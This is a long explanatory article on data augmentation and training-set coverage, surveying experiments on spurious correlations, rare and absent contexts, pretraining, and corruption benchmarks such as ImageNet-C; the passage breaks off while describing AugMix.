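# Data augmentation and training-set coverage: when augmenting data makes a model robust to rare shifts

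## What augmentation and coverage are

Data augmentation enlarges a machine learning training set by adding altered copies of its examples or computer-generated ones. Engineers use it when real examples are scarce or expensive to label. They also use it hoping that a model trained on more varied data will keep working in conditions absent from the original data. How well this works depends on what the original data contains and which features the alterations change.

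A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cow". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels match those that people supplied for the training set. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set, which contains examples held back from training. They usually draw both sets at random from one collection, so the test score is mainly a guide to how the model will do on similar data. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, such as images from a new hospital with a different scanner or from a camera in a different valley. The shift is rare when it leads to contexts (backgrounds, viewpoints, styles, wordings) that seldom or never occur in the training data.

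A cow on a beach has become the standard illustration. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial recognition service. The service labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

Augmentations range from simple to elaborate. An engineer can flip a photograph of a cow left to right and keep the label, or add noise by randomly changing each pixel's brightness a little. Cut-and-paste takes more work, because someone traces the cow's outline, cuts the cow out and pastes it onto a different photograph. For text, an engineer can paraphrase "the film bored me" as "I found the film dull" and keep the label "negative review". An engineer can also use an image generator to make a picture from the prompt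 "a cow on a beach at dusk" and add it to the training set with the label "cow".

*Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets* (2026) divides image augmentation into rule-based methods, which apply fixed transformations to existing images, and generative methods, which take new images from pretrained generators. It describes rule-based methods as limited because they vary images only at the pixel level. For robustness, though, the type of method matters less than the feature it changes. Cut-and-paste, for example, is rule-based, but it gives an animal a new background.

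### Coverage and dataset size

Coverage is the extent to which a training set contains examples that show the right answer in the contexts that matter. Ten thousand photographs of cows in one pasture make a large dataset with no coverage of beaches. Adding twenty photographs of cows on beaches would improve the coverage a good deal while barely increasing the dataset's size.

Some experiments vary coverage while holding the size of the training set fixed. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) sorts data points into five shells by their distance from the average point, then compares a training set drawn from all five shells with one of equal size that omits the outermost shell. With the second set, about a fifth of the evaluation points lie where the model has no training data. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026)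 reports that training a language model on sixteen questions from sixteen different topic clusters gave sharply higher accuracy than training it on sixteen from a single cluster.

The converse test holds coverage fixed and increases the size of the training set. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, used an image generator to make training sets from one half of the generator's range, then tested classifiers on images from regions further and further away. Doubling the number of training images from the same half left robustness practically unchanged, while training on images from the whole range gave complete robustness. The doubling result is more informative, because the whole-range result is close to true by construction when the test images no longer come from outside the training range.

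Friedman and Chowers measure a shift by its overlap with the support of the training data, meaning the set of inputs that have a non-zero chance of appearing there:

shift intensity = 1 − (size of the overlap between training support and shifted support) ÷ (size of the shifted support)

A value of 0 means that every shifted input could also have occurred in training, and values near 1 mean that almost none could. The measure ignores how often an input occurs, so a context with one example in a million counts as fully supported. This is a serious omission for rare contexts, but Friedman and Chowers accept it because they have in mind data spread fairly evenly over its support.

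Broader coverage can raise accuracy on some unseen settings and lower it on others. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), training driving models on two settings instead of one raised accuracy on one unseen urban setting from 60.6% to 70.1%. On another unseen setting, accuracy fell from 99.1% with one training setting to 94.1% with three.

### What researchers call it

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) defines "epistemic coverage" as the share of all valid answers to a question that a model gives. The phrase is not an established technical term for data augmentation or training-set coverage. In the paper's test, language models asked to write about a famous physicist named only about 6% of the people on a Wikipedia list. This result describes the models' outputs, and a narrow range of outputs need not come from a narrow training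 set.

In machine learning, "epistemic" usually describes uncertainty. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) glosses epistemic uncertainty as "I do not know because I have not experienced it", and illustrates it with several classifiers that agree on all the observed data and disagree elsewhere. This uncertainty depends directly on coverage. *SEVI* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in the real world, trained models on 20, 100 or 200 recorded failures from the same region of situations, and epistemic uncertainty in that region fell as the number of recordings rose.

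Most authors use the terms support, diversity or domain coverage. An assessment catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), calls for developers to quantify "application domain coverage". Its simplest measure divides the input space into a grid and checks whether every cell contains data. The catalogue lists augmentation among the ways to fill the gaps. The grid suits inputs with a few numerical dimensions rather than photographs. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues propose a combinatorial coverage metric, which concerns the combinations of attribute values in a dataset.

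"Coverage" has yet another meaning in conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. There, coverage is defined without reference to the training set, as the share of cases in which the candidate set contains the true answer. A method with 90% coverage misses the true answer one time in ten.

### Well covered, rare and absent contexts

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned the cow on the beach into a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. A network trained on them can reach a low error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", but it will then misclassify a cow on sand. The background is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but can't be relied on to predict it in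 new data.

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. Two rules are open to a classifier. The animal rule gives the label that fits the animal. The background rule answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. How well each rule fits depends on how many cows stand on sand, with an equal number of camels on grass:

| Cows on sand | Cows on sand, out of 500 | Training accuracy of the animal rule | Training accuracy of the background rule |
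|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 250 | 100% | 50% |
| Rare | 5 | 100% | 99% |
| Absent | 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, cows and sand each occur 500 times in the training set, but never together. Counting contexts alone would miss this gap, so the definition of coverage requires examples that show the right answer in each context.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal et al., 2021) defines these situations formally. It describes each input by a set of attributes, including the label, and uses test data in which all attribute values are equally likely. In low-data drift, some attribute value v is far less probable in training than in the test (p_train(v) ≪ p_test(v)). In unseen data shift, v never appears in training but does appear in the test (p_train(v) = 0 and p_test(v) > 0). The definition of unseen data shift also requires at least two other values of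 the attribute in training, since a model trained on only one background has had no chance to learn that backgrounds vary. In a spurious correlation, two attributes, such as the animal and the ground it stands on, depend on each other in training but are independent in the test.

In principle, a training set with a few counterexamples is very different from one with none. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) argues that if grass appears behind only 80% of the cows, a single dataset holds enough information to show that grass is not what makes a cow. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes this quantity explicitly as the rate of "bias-conflicting" examples, which a learner can exploit. But a learner may not exploit them. In the toy version of the problem in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*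 (2021), animal and background match in 95% to 99% of cases and the animal's signal is a hundred times weaker than the background's, so a rule based on the background is nearly always right and far easier to find.

### A formal description

A training example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is its label. An augmentation replaces it with (x′, y), where x′ is drawn at random from a distribution A(x′ | x). For flips, A gives the original and its mirror image a probability of one half each. For cut-and-paste, A spreads the probability over all the available backgrounds. If an image generator works from the label alone, A depends on y, not x. Training then searches for a rule h that minimizes the average loss between h(x′) and y.

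The procedure assumes that the label y is still correct for the altered input x′. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, write this as f(gx) = f(x), where f is the true relation between input and answer and g is the alteration. Rotating a picture of a cat meets this condition because the picture still shows a cat. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down breaks it by producing a 9, and a paraphrase that drops the word "not" can reverse the label of a review. Akbar and colleagues point out that choosing g requires prior knowledge of f.

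Augmentation protects against a shift only if the altered inputs also resemble those the model will see after the shift. Flipping images of cows on grass, for example, doesn't show the model cows on any other background. Wiles and colleagues, who trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods, found that ready-made augmentations helped when they imitated an attribute that varied in the data. Random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets of coloured objects but hurt performance on a dataset of tissue images.

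The two requirements conflict, because a larger alteration reaches more distant inputs but is more likely to make the label wrong. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) describes the compromise by dividing up an image's features. Some features belong to the object. Others, such as which way an animal faces, vary between pictures in the same way in every domain. The rest depend on the domain, which here is the camera that took the picture. A few of these are useful (savanna or forest), and others are incidental (two trees or three). A generic augmentation such as a flip changes only the direction the animal faces, while a targeted augmentation randomises the incidental background details and keeps the habitat.

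Akbar and colleagues compare an augmentation that keeps the label valid to an experimental intervention. Pasting a cow onto a random background breaks the link between animal and background, as physically moving the cow to a beach would. In their analysis, this reduces the bias in what the model learns when the augmentation varies the spurious features.

### The argument from two indistinguishable rules

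The case against relying on augmentation has four steps.

1. Two rules give the correct label for every training example, and give different labels for some inputs that the training set lacks.
2. The augmentation preserves their agreement: for every altered input x′ that A can produce, both rules still return the label y.
3. Both rules therefore make no errors on the augmented training set, however many altered copies it contains.
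4. Training judges rules by their errors on that set, so nothing in the data favours either rule. The choice falls to the model's inductive bias, the built-in tendency of its architecture, its starting point and its training procedure to arrive at some rules sooner than others.

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 500 of camels, all on sand. A rule that uses the animal and a rule that uses the background both score 1,000 out of 1,000. If a mirror image of every photograph is added, both score 2,000 out of 2,000, and more flips would not separate them.

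Suppose we then cut out each of the original animals and paste it onto grass or sand, chosen by coin toss. About 500 of the 1,000 new pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The animal rule still scores 100% on the enlarged set, but the background rule drops to about 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75%, so training now penalizes it.

The collection now covers a previously absent combination well, without any new photographs. The missing information came from whoever supplied the outlines, which mark the pixels that make the picture a cow, something the labels alone never did. Augmentation can therefore repair a poorly covered set, but it has to bring in knowledge that the examples and their labels lack. Cut-and-paste on real wildlife photographs depends on supplied outlines in the same way. The repair is also limited to the available backgrounds, so a rule that ignores grass and sand but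 answers "camel" for snow would still score 100%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the fourth step in working systems. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting point. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, the models performed alike on ordinary tests but differently on tests for particular weaknesses. These differences show that the training data did not determine which of the models the procedure would return. If every model had failed in the same way, a conflict between the training data and the task could have been the cause.

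For linear models there is a proof. Gao and colleagues suppose that a model trains on data from D domains, each with unlimited examples, and that p features depend on the domain. If D is smaller than p, the expected error on new domains exceeds the best achievable error by at least

C × (1 − D ÷ p)

where C is a constant that grows with the differences between domains and with the importance of the useful domain features. With 50 cameras and 505 such features the second factor is 0.90, and more photographs from the same 50 cameras do not reduce it. In this setting generic augmentation yields exactly the same model as no augmentation. Targeted augmentation removes the accidental features from the count, and once there are enough domains for the useful ones, the bound on the excess error falls roughly in proportion to log D ÷ D.

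Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, reach a related result for data from several environments. If the spurious features behave the same way in every environment, even unlimited data can leave the right features unidentifiable. A few diverse environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. The researchers also show that good coverage may not be enough. If a standard but unproved kind of assumption about computational hardness holds, then in some problems the data identify the right features but no efficient algorithm can find them.

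### Limits of the argument

Although the augmented data do not distinguish between the rules, the model may still learn the right one if its inductive bias favours it. Wiles and colleagues report a clear example from dSprites, a set of simple synthetic images of coloured shapes. Every method they tried generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but the methods did not generalise perfectly to unseen colours when the task was to name the shape. Colour was evidently the easier feature for these models, so the outcome depended on whether colour or shape was the label.

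Architecture also affects robustness. In experiments by Friedman and Chowers, a convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, lost less accuracy under shift than models with weaker built-in assumptions. Pretraining on other data is another source of bias, and it can supply contexts that the final training set lacks. Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining was among the strongest methods for rare and unseen attribute values, although it did not always help on their tissue and wildlife images.

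Augmentation can also change a model's inductive bias, even when it isn't designed for the shift. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, generic augmentation did not improve accuracy on new domains with 100,000 training examples, as their theory predicts, but it did with 5,000. A model can fit a small training set by using irrelevant details to memorise individual examples, and this stops working when augmentation varies those details. The benefit was smaller than that of targeted augmentation unless the number of domains was very large.

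The second step of the argument seldom holds exactly outside toy examples. Strong colour distortion makes some grass look like sand, so the background rule makes a few errors and training favours it less. Friedman and Chowers trained classifiers with and without RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard alterations. It slowed the loss of accuracy under shift for every model they tested, but a sharp drop of around 10% remained. They suggest that the alterations may have helped by widening the support of the training data.

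A similar gap also appears in field photographs. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from fixed wildlife cameras, using random crops, flips and colour distortion. It mislabelled 19.06% of animal images from cameras used in training and 41.04% of those from new cameras. The augmentation did not make up for the missing locations, but these figures don't show how much worse the classifier would have done without it, or how many images from a new location would have closed the gap. Finding that number requires experiments that control how often a context appears in training.

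## Experiments that control how often a context appears in training

Researchers can control how often a context appears by building a dataset from a few known features and choosing how often each combination occurs. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) did this in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, using sequences of numbers to stand in for the sentences used in natural language processing (NLP). They suspected that counterexamples to a misleading feature would stop a network from using that feature without getting it to use the right one.

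### Number sequences with a weak and a strong feature

The classifier takes a sequence of ten numbers and outputs 1 or 0. The correct output depends only on a "strong" feature, which in the hardest version of the task is two equal numbers side by side anywhere in the sequence. A "weak" feature, the number 2 anywhere in the sequence, is much easier to detect but doesn't determine the correct output. The initial training set has 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither, so a network that only detects a 2 classifies all of them correctly.

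A counterexample contains one feature without the other. The sequences below differ only in their third and fifth numbers:

| Kind of sequence | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 14 8 2 37 37 5 21 40 9 16 | 1 |
| Neither feature | 14 8 6 37 12 5 21 40 9 16 | 0 |
| Weak-only counterexample | 14 8 2 37 12 5 21 40 9 16 | 0 |
| Strong-only counterexample | 14 8 6 37 37 5 21 40 9 16 | 1 |

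If the strong feature is a cow and the weak one is grass, a weak-only example is a pasture without a cow, and a strong-only example is a cow on a beach. Weak-only examples are usually far easier to produce. For example, shared words are a weak feature when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A simple template can produce "man bites dog" and "dog bites man", which share every word although neither follows from the other. A person probably has to write a sentence that follows from another without sharing its words. Jha and colleagues describe most applied work on augmentation in NLP up to 2020 as adding weak-only examples.

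They added counterexamples of each kind in ten different amounts, from 0 to 100,000, and tried all 100 combinations. They did this for four strong features, usually from three random starting points, and trained 1,191 models in all. Each model was a small LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, with about 13 million parameters. The test sequences used a separate vocabulary, so a model could not pass by memorising pairs such as "37 37".

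Jha and colleagues measured the difficulty of each of the four strong features by its minimum description length, roughly the number of bits needed to correct a network's predictions while it learns to detect the feature. Detecting a 1 anywhere in the sequence took about 280 bits. Detecting a pair at the start took 80,000, a first number equal to the last 120,000, and a pair anywhere 250,000.

A regression over all the models separates the effects of the two kinds of counterexample. Weak-only accuracy is the share of weak-only test sequences that a model labels correctly, and strong-only accuracy is the corresponding share for strong-only sequences.

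| Added to the training set | Effect on weak-only accuracy | Effect on strong-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More weak-only examples | 0.37 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| More strong-only examples | −0.14 | 0.46 |

These are standardised coefficients for the logarithm of the number of examples, so 0.37 does not mean 37 percentage points. The regression also controls for training-set size and label balance. In the cow example, adding empty pastures taught the network that grass alone does not make a cow, but did not help it recognise a cow on a beach. This holds on average, but for the two features of medium difficulty, weak-only examples did raise strong-only accuracy, by less than a third as much as they raised weak-only accuracy.

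### Zero, ten and two thousand counterexamples

For the hardest feature, Jha and colleagues tested every combination of strong-only and weak-only sequence counts. When the training set held 0 or 10 strong-only sequences, adding weak-only sequences, even up to 100,000, did not affect the error on strong-only tests. Likewise, adding strong-only sequences did not reduce the error on weak-only tests when the training set held 0 or 10 weak-only sequences.

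The result for zero is another case of two rules that the training data can't distinguish. Without strong-only examples, "answer 1 if there is a pair" and "answer 1 if there is a pair and a 2" both fit every training sequence. Weak-only examples rule out "answer 1 if there is a 2", but neither of these two rules. The result for ten is more informative because those ten sequences contradict the rule that requires both a pair and a 2, but they were too few to change what this network learned.

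When strong-only sequences made up around 1% of the training data (about 2,000 sequences), adding weak-only sequences could make the results worse. Jha and colleagues suggest that the network had stopped relying on the 2 alone but had too little data to learn what a pair is. It may have learned particular combinations of neighbouring numbers instead, which would be useless on the separate test vocabulary.

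Small numbers of counterexamples can also produce a misleading improvement. As the number of strong-only sequences rose to about 2,000, accuracy on those sequences rose, but accuracy on weak-only sequences and on sequences with neither feature stayed flat or fell. A network would show this pattern if it had started to answer 1 whenever there was no 2. Testing it only on strong-only sequences would make the augmentation appear to have worked. Above about 2,000, all four accuracies rose together, which a rule based on the 2 alone cannot explain.

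Jha and colleagues conclude too broadly that augmentation has no effect if the strong feature very rarely or never occurs without the weak one. In their own data, the network learned to use the easiest strong feature, the presence of a 1, even with 10,000 sequences containing both features for every sequence containing only the weak one. For the hardest feature, the network did not learn the right rule even when these two kinds of sequence were equally common, unless there were also a great many sequences containing only the strong feature.

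*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, gives a clearer counterexample. It repeated the number task without any strong-only sequences in training. When the strong feature was a 1, replacing 200 of the 200,000 sequences with weak-only ones was enough for zero error on every kind of test sequence, including strong-only ones. A rule requiring both a 1 and a 2 also fit the training data, but the network didn't learn it. The missing context therefore did no harm when the strong feature was as easy to detect as the weak one. When the strong feature was harder to detect, the network failed on strong-only tests even if weak-only sequences made up a large part of the training set.

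Jha and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the original experiment. They used a small network and a toy task with one weak feature, while real sentences contain many. They also kept the initial training set at 200,000 sequences, so we cannot tell from their results whether the threshold is about 2,000 examples or about 1% of the data. An engineer with ten million examples would need about 2,000 counterexamples in the first case and about 100,000 in the second.

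### Why a few counterexamples can fail

A theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) connects the frequency of counterexamples to the difficulty of the features. In a simplified model of the data, a network learns the spurious feature faster than the true one early in training if

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the true feature, and α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. With 1% counterexamples, the factor 2α − 1 is 0.98, so the model learns the spurious feature first if it is more than about 2% stronger than the true one. With 25% counterexamples, the spurious feature must be more than twice as strong, and with 50% the condition can't hold. Going from no counterexamples to 1% therefore changes very little at this stage, unless the two features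 are almost equally strong.

The theorem covers only the start of training. Later, a network could learn the true feature from examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label, but if there are few such examples, it can also memorise them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons is critical for accuracy on rare groups of training examples but matters very little for common groups. Networks that memorise rare examples do well on them in training but badly on new examples of the same kind.

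In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), image classifiers often reached perfect training accuracy on the groups in which a misleading feature pointed to the wrong label, but their worst-group accuracy on new images was below 10% in several cases. It was especially low when the misleading feature was simple, such as background brightness or a watermark. Training accuracy on a rare context is therefore a poor guide to whether the training set contains enough examples of it.

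### How pretraining changes the number

Lovering and colleagues tested whether the pattern from the number sequences also holds for pretrained language models, which have already learned from a large body of text. They took BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, all released in 2018 or 2019, and trained them further, or fine-tuned them, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the true feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the misleading feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical and leaves only the misleading feature.

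Across 20 such pairs of features, they varied the share of weak-only sentences from 0% to 50% of a training set that began with 2,000 sentences, and recorded the smallest share at which a model made practically no errors. This share tended to be smaller when the true feature was easier to extract relative to the misleading one, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the true feature was the easier of the two, the models needed no weak-only sentences. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the test to models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning and also found a bias towards easily extracted features.

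Strong-only sentences, which contain the true feature without the misleading one that usually accompanies it, are hard to generate in natural language, so Lovering and colleagues left them out of both training and testing. Their results show when a model stops being misled, but not whether it would recognise the true feature on its own, which is the harder part of the number task.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, included both kinds. They paired four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". In the basic training sets, the two features always agreed. In other versions, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the sentences with ones where the features conflicted and the label followed the linguistic feature. They then tested the models on conflicting sentences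 built from different templates.

They also varied the amount of pretraining. They trained RoBERTa from scratch on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared these models with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion.

| Words of pretraining text | Conflicting sentences at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was still incomplete at 1% |
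| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly under way at 0% |

In a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against capital letters at the start of every word, the public model needed 10 conflicting sentences among 10,000 to follow the linguistic feature. The models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. In tasks where the surface feature was the word "the", the public model usually followed the linguistic feature without any conflicting sentences, even though "the" predicted every training label.

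Most of the models with little pretraining could learn the linguistic features when nothing competed with them, but models needed far more pretraining text before they favored those features over competing ones. The pretraining text thus supplied a useful inductive bias where the fine-tuning data didn't determine which features to use. These models are small by current standards, so the direction of the trend is a better guide than the exact counts.

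Results were less favourable on more realistic tasks. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested models on identifying paraphrases and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The pretrained models' robustness came from a small number of counterexamples in the training data. When these were scarce, the models did no better than models trained from scratch. Warstadt and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Judging whether one sentence follows from another takes knowledge of grammar, meaning and the world, so models probably need much more pretraining to prefer the right features for this task than to prefer verb endings. When counterexamples were scarcest, Tu and colleagues had some success with training on related tasks at the same time, which mainly helped the models generalise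 from the few counterexamples they had.

### Rare and absent colours in image data

Wiles and colleagues compared different augmentation methods on images, which none of these language experiments does for text. They tested the methods under the same conditions, for both rare and absent contexts, on six datasets. In dSprites, the classifier must name a shape (heart, ellipse or square) that may be red, green or blue. Shapes3D shows simple solids in a computer-drawn room, MPI3D shows objects on a robotic arm, and SmallNORB shows toys photographed from many angles. Camelyon17 contains real tissue images from different hospitals, and iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from different cameras.

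Wiles and colleagues tested two types of augmentation, as well as pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Heuristic augmentation applies rule-based alterations such as random crops and colour changes. Learned augmentation uses a network called CycleGAN, which is trained to change one attribute of an image, such as its colour, and keep the rest. This requires knowing the attribute of each training image. Under spurious correlation and low-data drift, they varied the number N of images from the scarce part of the data, and for unseen data shift they set N to zero. They compared the methods with a standard network for which any scarce images were already sampled more often than their share of the data.

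| Setting | Training images in dSprites | Heuristic augmentation | Learned augmentation | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Each shape in its own colour, plus N images that pair colour and shape at random | Crops and colour changes helped consistently | Best | Helped consistently |
| Low-data drift | All shapes in red and green, plus N blue images | Crops and colour changes gave some improvement | Some improvement | Best |
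| Unseen data shift | All shapes in red and green, no blue images | Crops and colour changes ranked among the two best methods | Did well | Ranked among the two best methods |

Augmentation thus helped with both rare and absent colours, which counts against any general claim that it cannot protect a model in a context missing from the training set. But the absent context here differs from the missing cow on sand. Even without blue, the training set shows every shape in red and in green, so colour already fails to predict shape. The model has to extend its colour invariance to one more colour, which random colour changes train it to do.

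Wiles and colleagues did not test a spurious correlation with N = 0, in which every heart is red and every red shape is a heart. This would be the counterpart of the missing cow. They always included at least one image that broke the pattern, arguing that the correct label is ill defined without one. Their experiments therefore do not test augmentation when the training data give no reason to prefer shape over colour.

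The success of learned augmentation under spurious correlation fits this reading. All three colours are common there, and only certain combinations are scarce. CycleGAN can therefore learn what each colour looks like and produce the scarce combinations, using the attribute labels as extra knowledge. When blue is absent from training, CycleGAN cannot learn what it looks like, which may be why its advantage over the other methods disappears.

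Results also varied widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. When Wiles and colleagues tested standard alterations one at a time on unseen contexts, none gave a large improvement on every dataset. Inverting an image's colours raised accuracy on dSprites and Shapes3D but lowered it on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam. For unseen hospitals, the best methods were augmentation and DANN, a training method that discourages the model from learning features that a second network could use to identify the hospital. For unseen wildlife cameras, changing the network architecture worked better than any augmentation. When the whole training set was small, heuristic augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation remained effective.

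### Several shifts at once

A model can face several shifts at once, such as an unfamiliar scanner and an unusual mix of patients at a new hospital. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined the three settings of Wiles and colleagues, for example by linking shape to background colour while leaving out one object colour. They trained more than 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on eight datasets. They set the shifts themselves in five controlled datasets and used the existing shifts in three real-world datasets of wildlife, tissue and satellite images.

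The table below shows average accuracy with and without pretraining on ImageNet. ResNet18 is a standard image network, and the second row is the average over four kinds of heuristic augmentation.

| | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Heuristic augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |

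These figures largely confirm the earlier ranking. On the controlled datasets, pretraining alone added 19 points, augmentation alone added 7, and augmentation on top of pretraining added 2. Jeon and colleagues conclude that heuristic augmentation has the best overall performance. That is true among the methods they compared under equal conditions, but they applied pretraining to all of them, and it made a bigger difference. They did not include CycleGAN, so their results do not test its first place under spurious correlation.

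Augmentation without pretraining lowered average accuracy on real-world images by almost 3 points. Most of the drop came from the tissue images, where accuracy fell from 82.8% to 74.2%. Accuracy on satellite images rose from 27.1% to 29.7%. With pretraining, augmentation appeared to help on all three datasets.

The gain for pretrained models may be smaller than it looks. Jeon and colleagues say they used ResNet18 as the base network for all methods, but their table of computing requirements lists 11,640 MiB of memory for the augmented models on iWildCam. This matches the figure for the larger ResNet50 and is more than three times the figure for ResNet18. If the accuracy figures also come from ResNet50, they should be compared with ResNet50's average of 67.8%, and augmentation added only half a percentage point.

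Wiles and colleagues had found that the best method changed with the type of shift, but Jeon and colleagues found that a method that helped with one type tended to help with the others. They also saw clear gains from heuristic augmentation on very small training sets, some with fewer than 100 images, where Wiles and colleagues had seen it do poorly. Some of these gains were unrelated to shifts, because augmentation also raised accuracy when training and test data had the same distribution.

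Spurious correlation was the hardest of the three settings, followed by absent and then rare attribute values. It was harder on its own than rare and absent values combined, and adding either of them to it barely lowered accuracy. Jeon and colleagues set the share of counterexamples at 1%, which in the controlled datasets came to about eleven images in dSprites, two in a set of celebrity portraits and one in Shapes3D. These counts are close to the range in which ten strong-only sequences had no effect on the small LSTM.

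They also tested general-purpose models from 2021 to 2024, trained on large collections of images and text, to see whether such broad training removes the need for examples from the new setting. Without further training, these models averaged 82% on the controlled datasets but only 32% on the real-world ones. One of them, LLaVA-1.5, scored 4.6% on the wildlife photographs and 51.1% on the tissue images, where random guessing would score about 50%. After fine-tuning on images from each dataset, it scored 91.1% and 95.3%.

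## ImageNet classifiers trained on altered images

ImageNet contains about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, too many for anyone to count how often each context occurs. A researcher can still test a classifier in a context that its training set didn't cover. One way is to damage the test photographs, for example with artificial fog, and keep that kind of damage out of training. The labels remain correct because the damage doesn't change which object is in the photograph.

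### Corrupted test images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this idea into a standard test called ImageNet-C. It has 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Three add noise, four blur the image, four imitate weather or lighting, and four imitate digital damage such as heavy compression. The usual score compares a model with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For each corruption c, it is

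CE_c = 100 × (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (the same sum for AlexNet)

If a model mislabels 40% of foggy images and AlexNet mislabels 80%, the model scores 50 on fog. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

An earlier experiment suggested that training on a corruption would help only with that corruption. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared two kinds of noise that look similar to people. Uniform noise makes each pixel a little brighter or darker at random, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on uniform noise recognised images with that noise better than people did. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on images with uniform noise, which means about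 6% accuracy with the 16 classes used.

Training on a wider variety of distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. The first network's training distortions included low contrast, two kinds of filtering, rotation and salt-and-pepper noise, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023). Both networks did well on the distortions they had trained on, but their accuracy on the missing noise was 11% to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise. The training images were consistent with both a general rule for recognising objects through any noise and a narrower rule for recognising them through the training distortions, and the networks learned something close to the narrower rule.

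The choice of noise matters, however. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers with two other kinds of noise, Gaussian and speckle, after tuning their strength. The classifiers generalised well to unseen corruptions and matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C.

An average score across corruptions can hide large differences between them. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) report that a network trained with speckle noise scored on average about 31 points better than a standard network on the three noise corruptions, but about 3 points better on the other twelve.

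### AugMix and DeepAugment

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, looked for an augmentation that would help with corruptions nobody had foreseen. At the time, good classifiers mislabelled 22% of ordinary ImageNet test images and 64% of those in ImageNet-C. AugMix alters each training photograph as follows:

1. Apply one, two or three random operations in a row to a copy of the photograph. The operations include rotating it, shifting it and reducing the number of colour levels.
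2. Do the same to two more copies, with new random choices.
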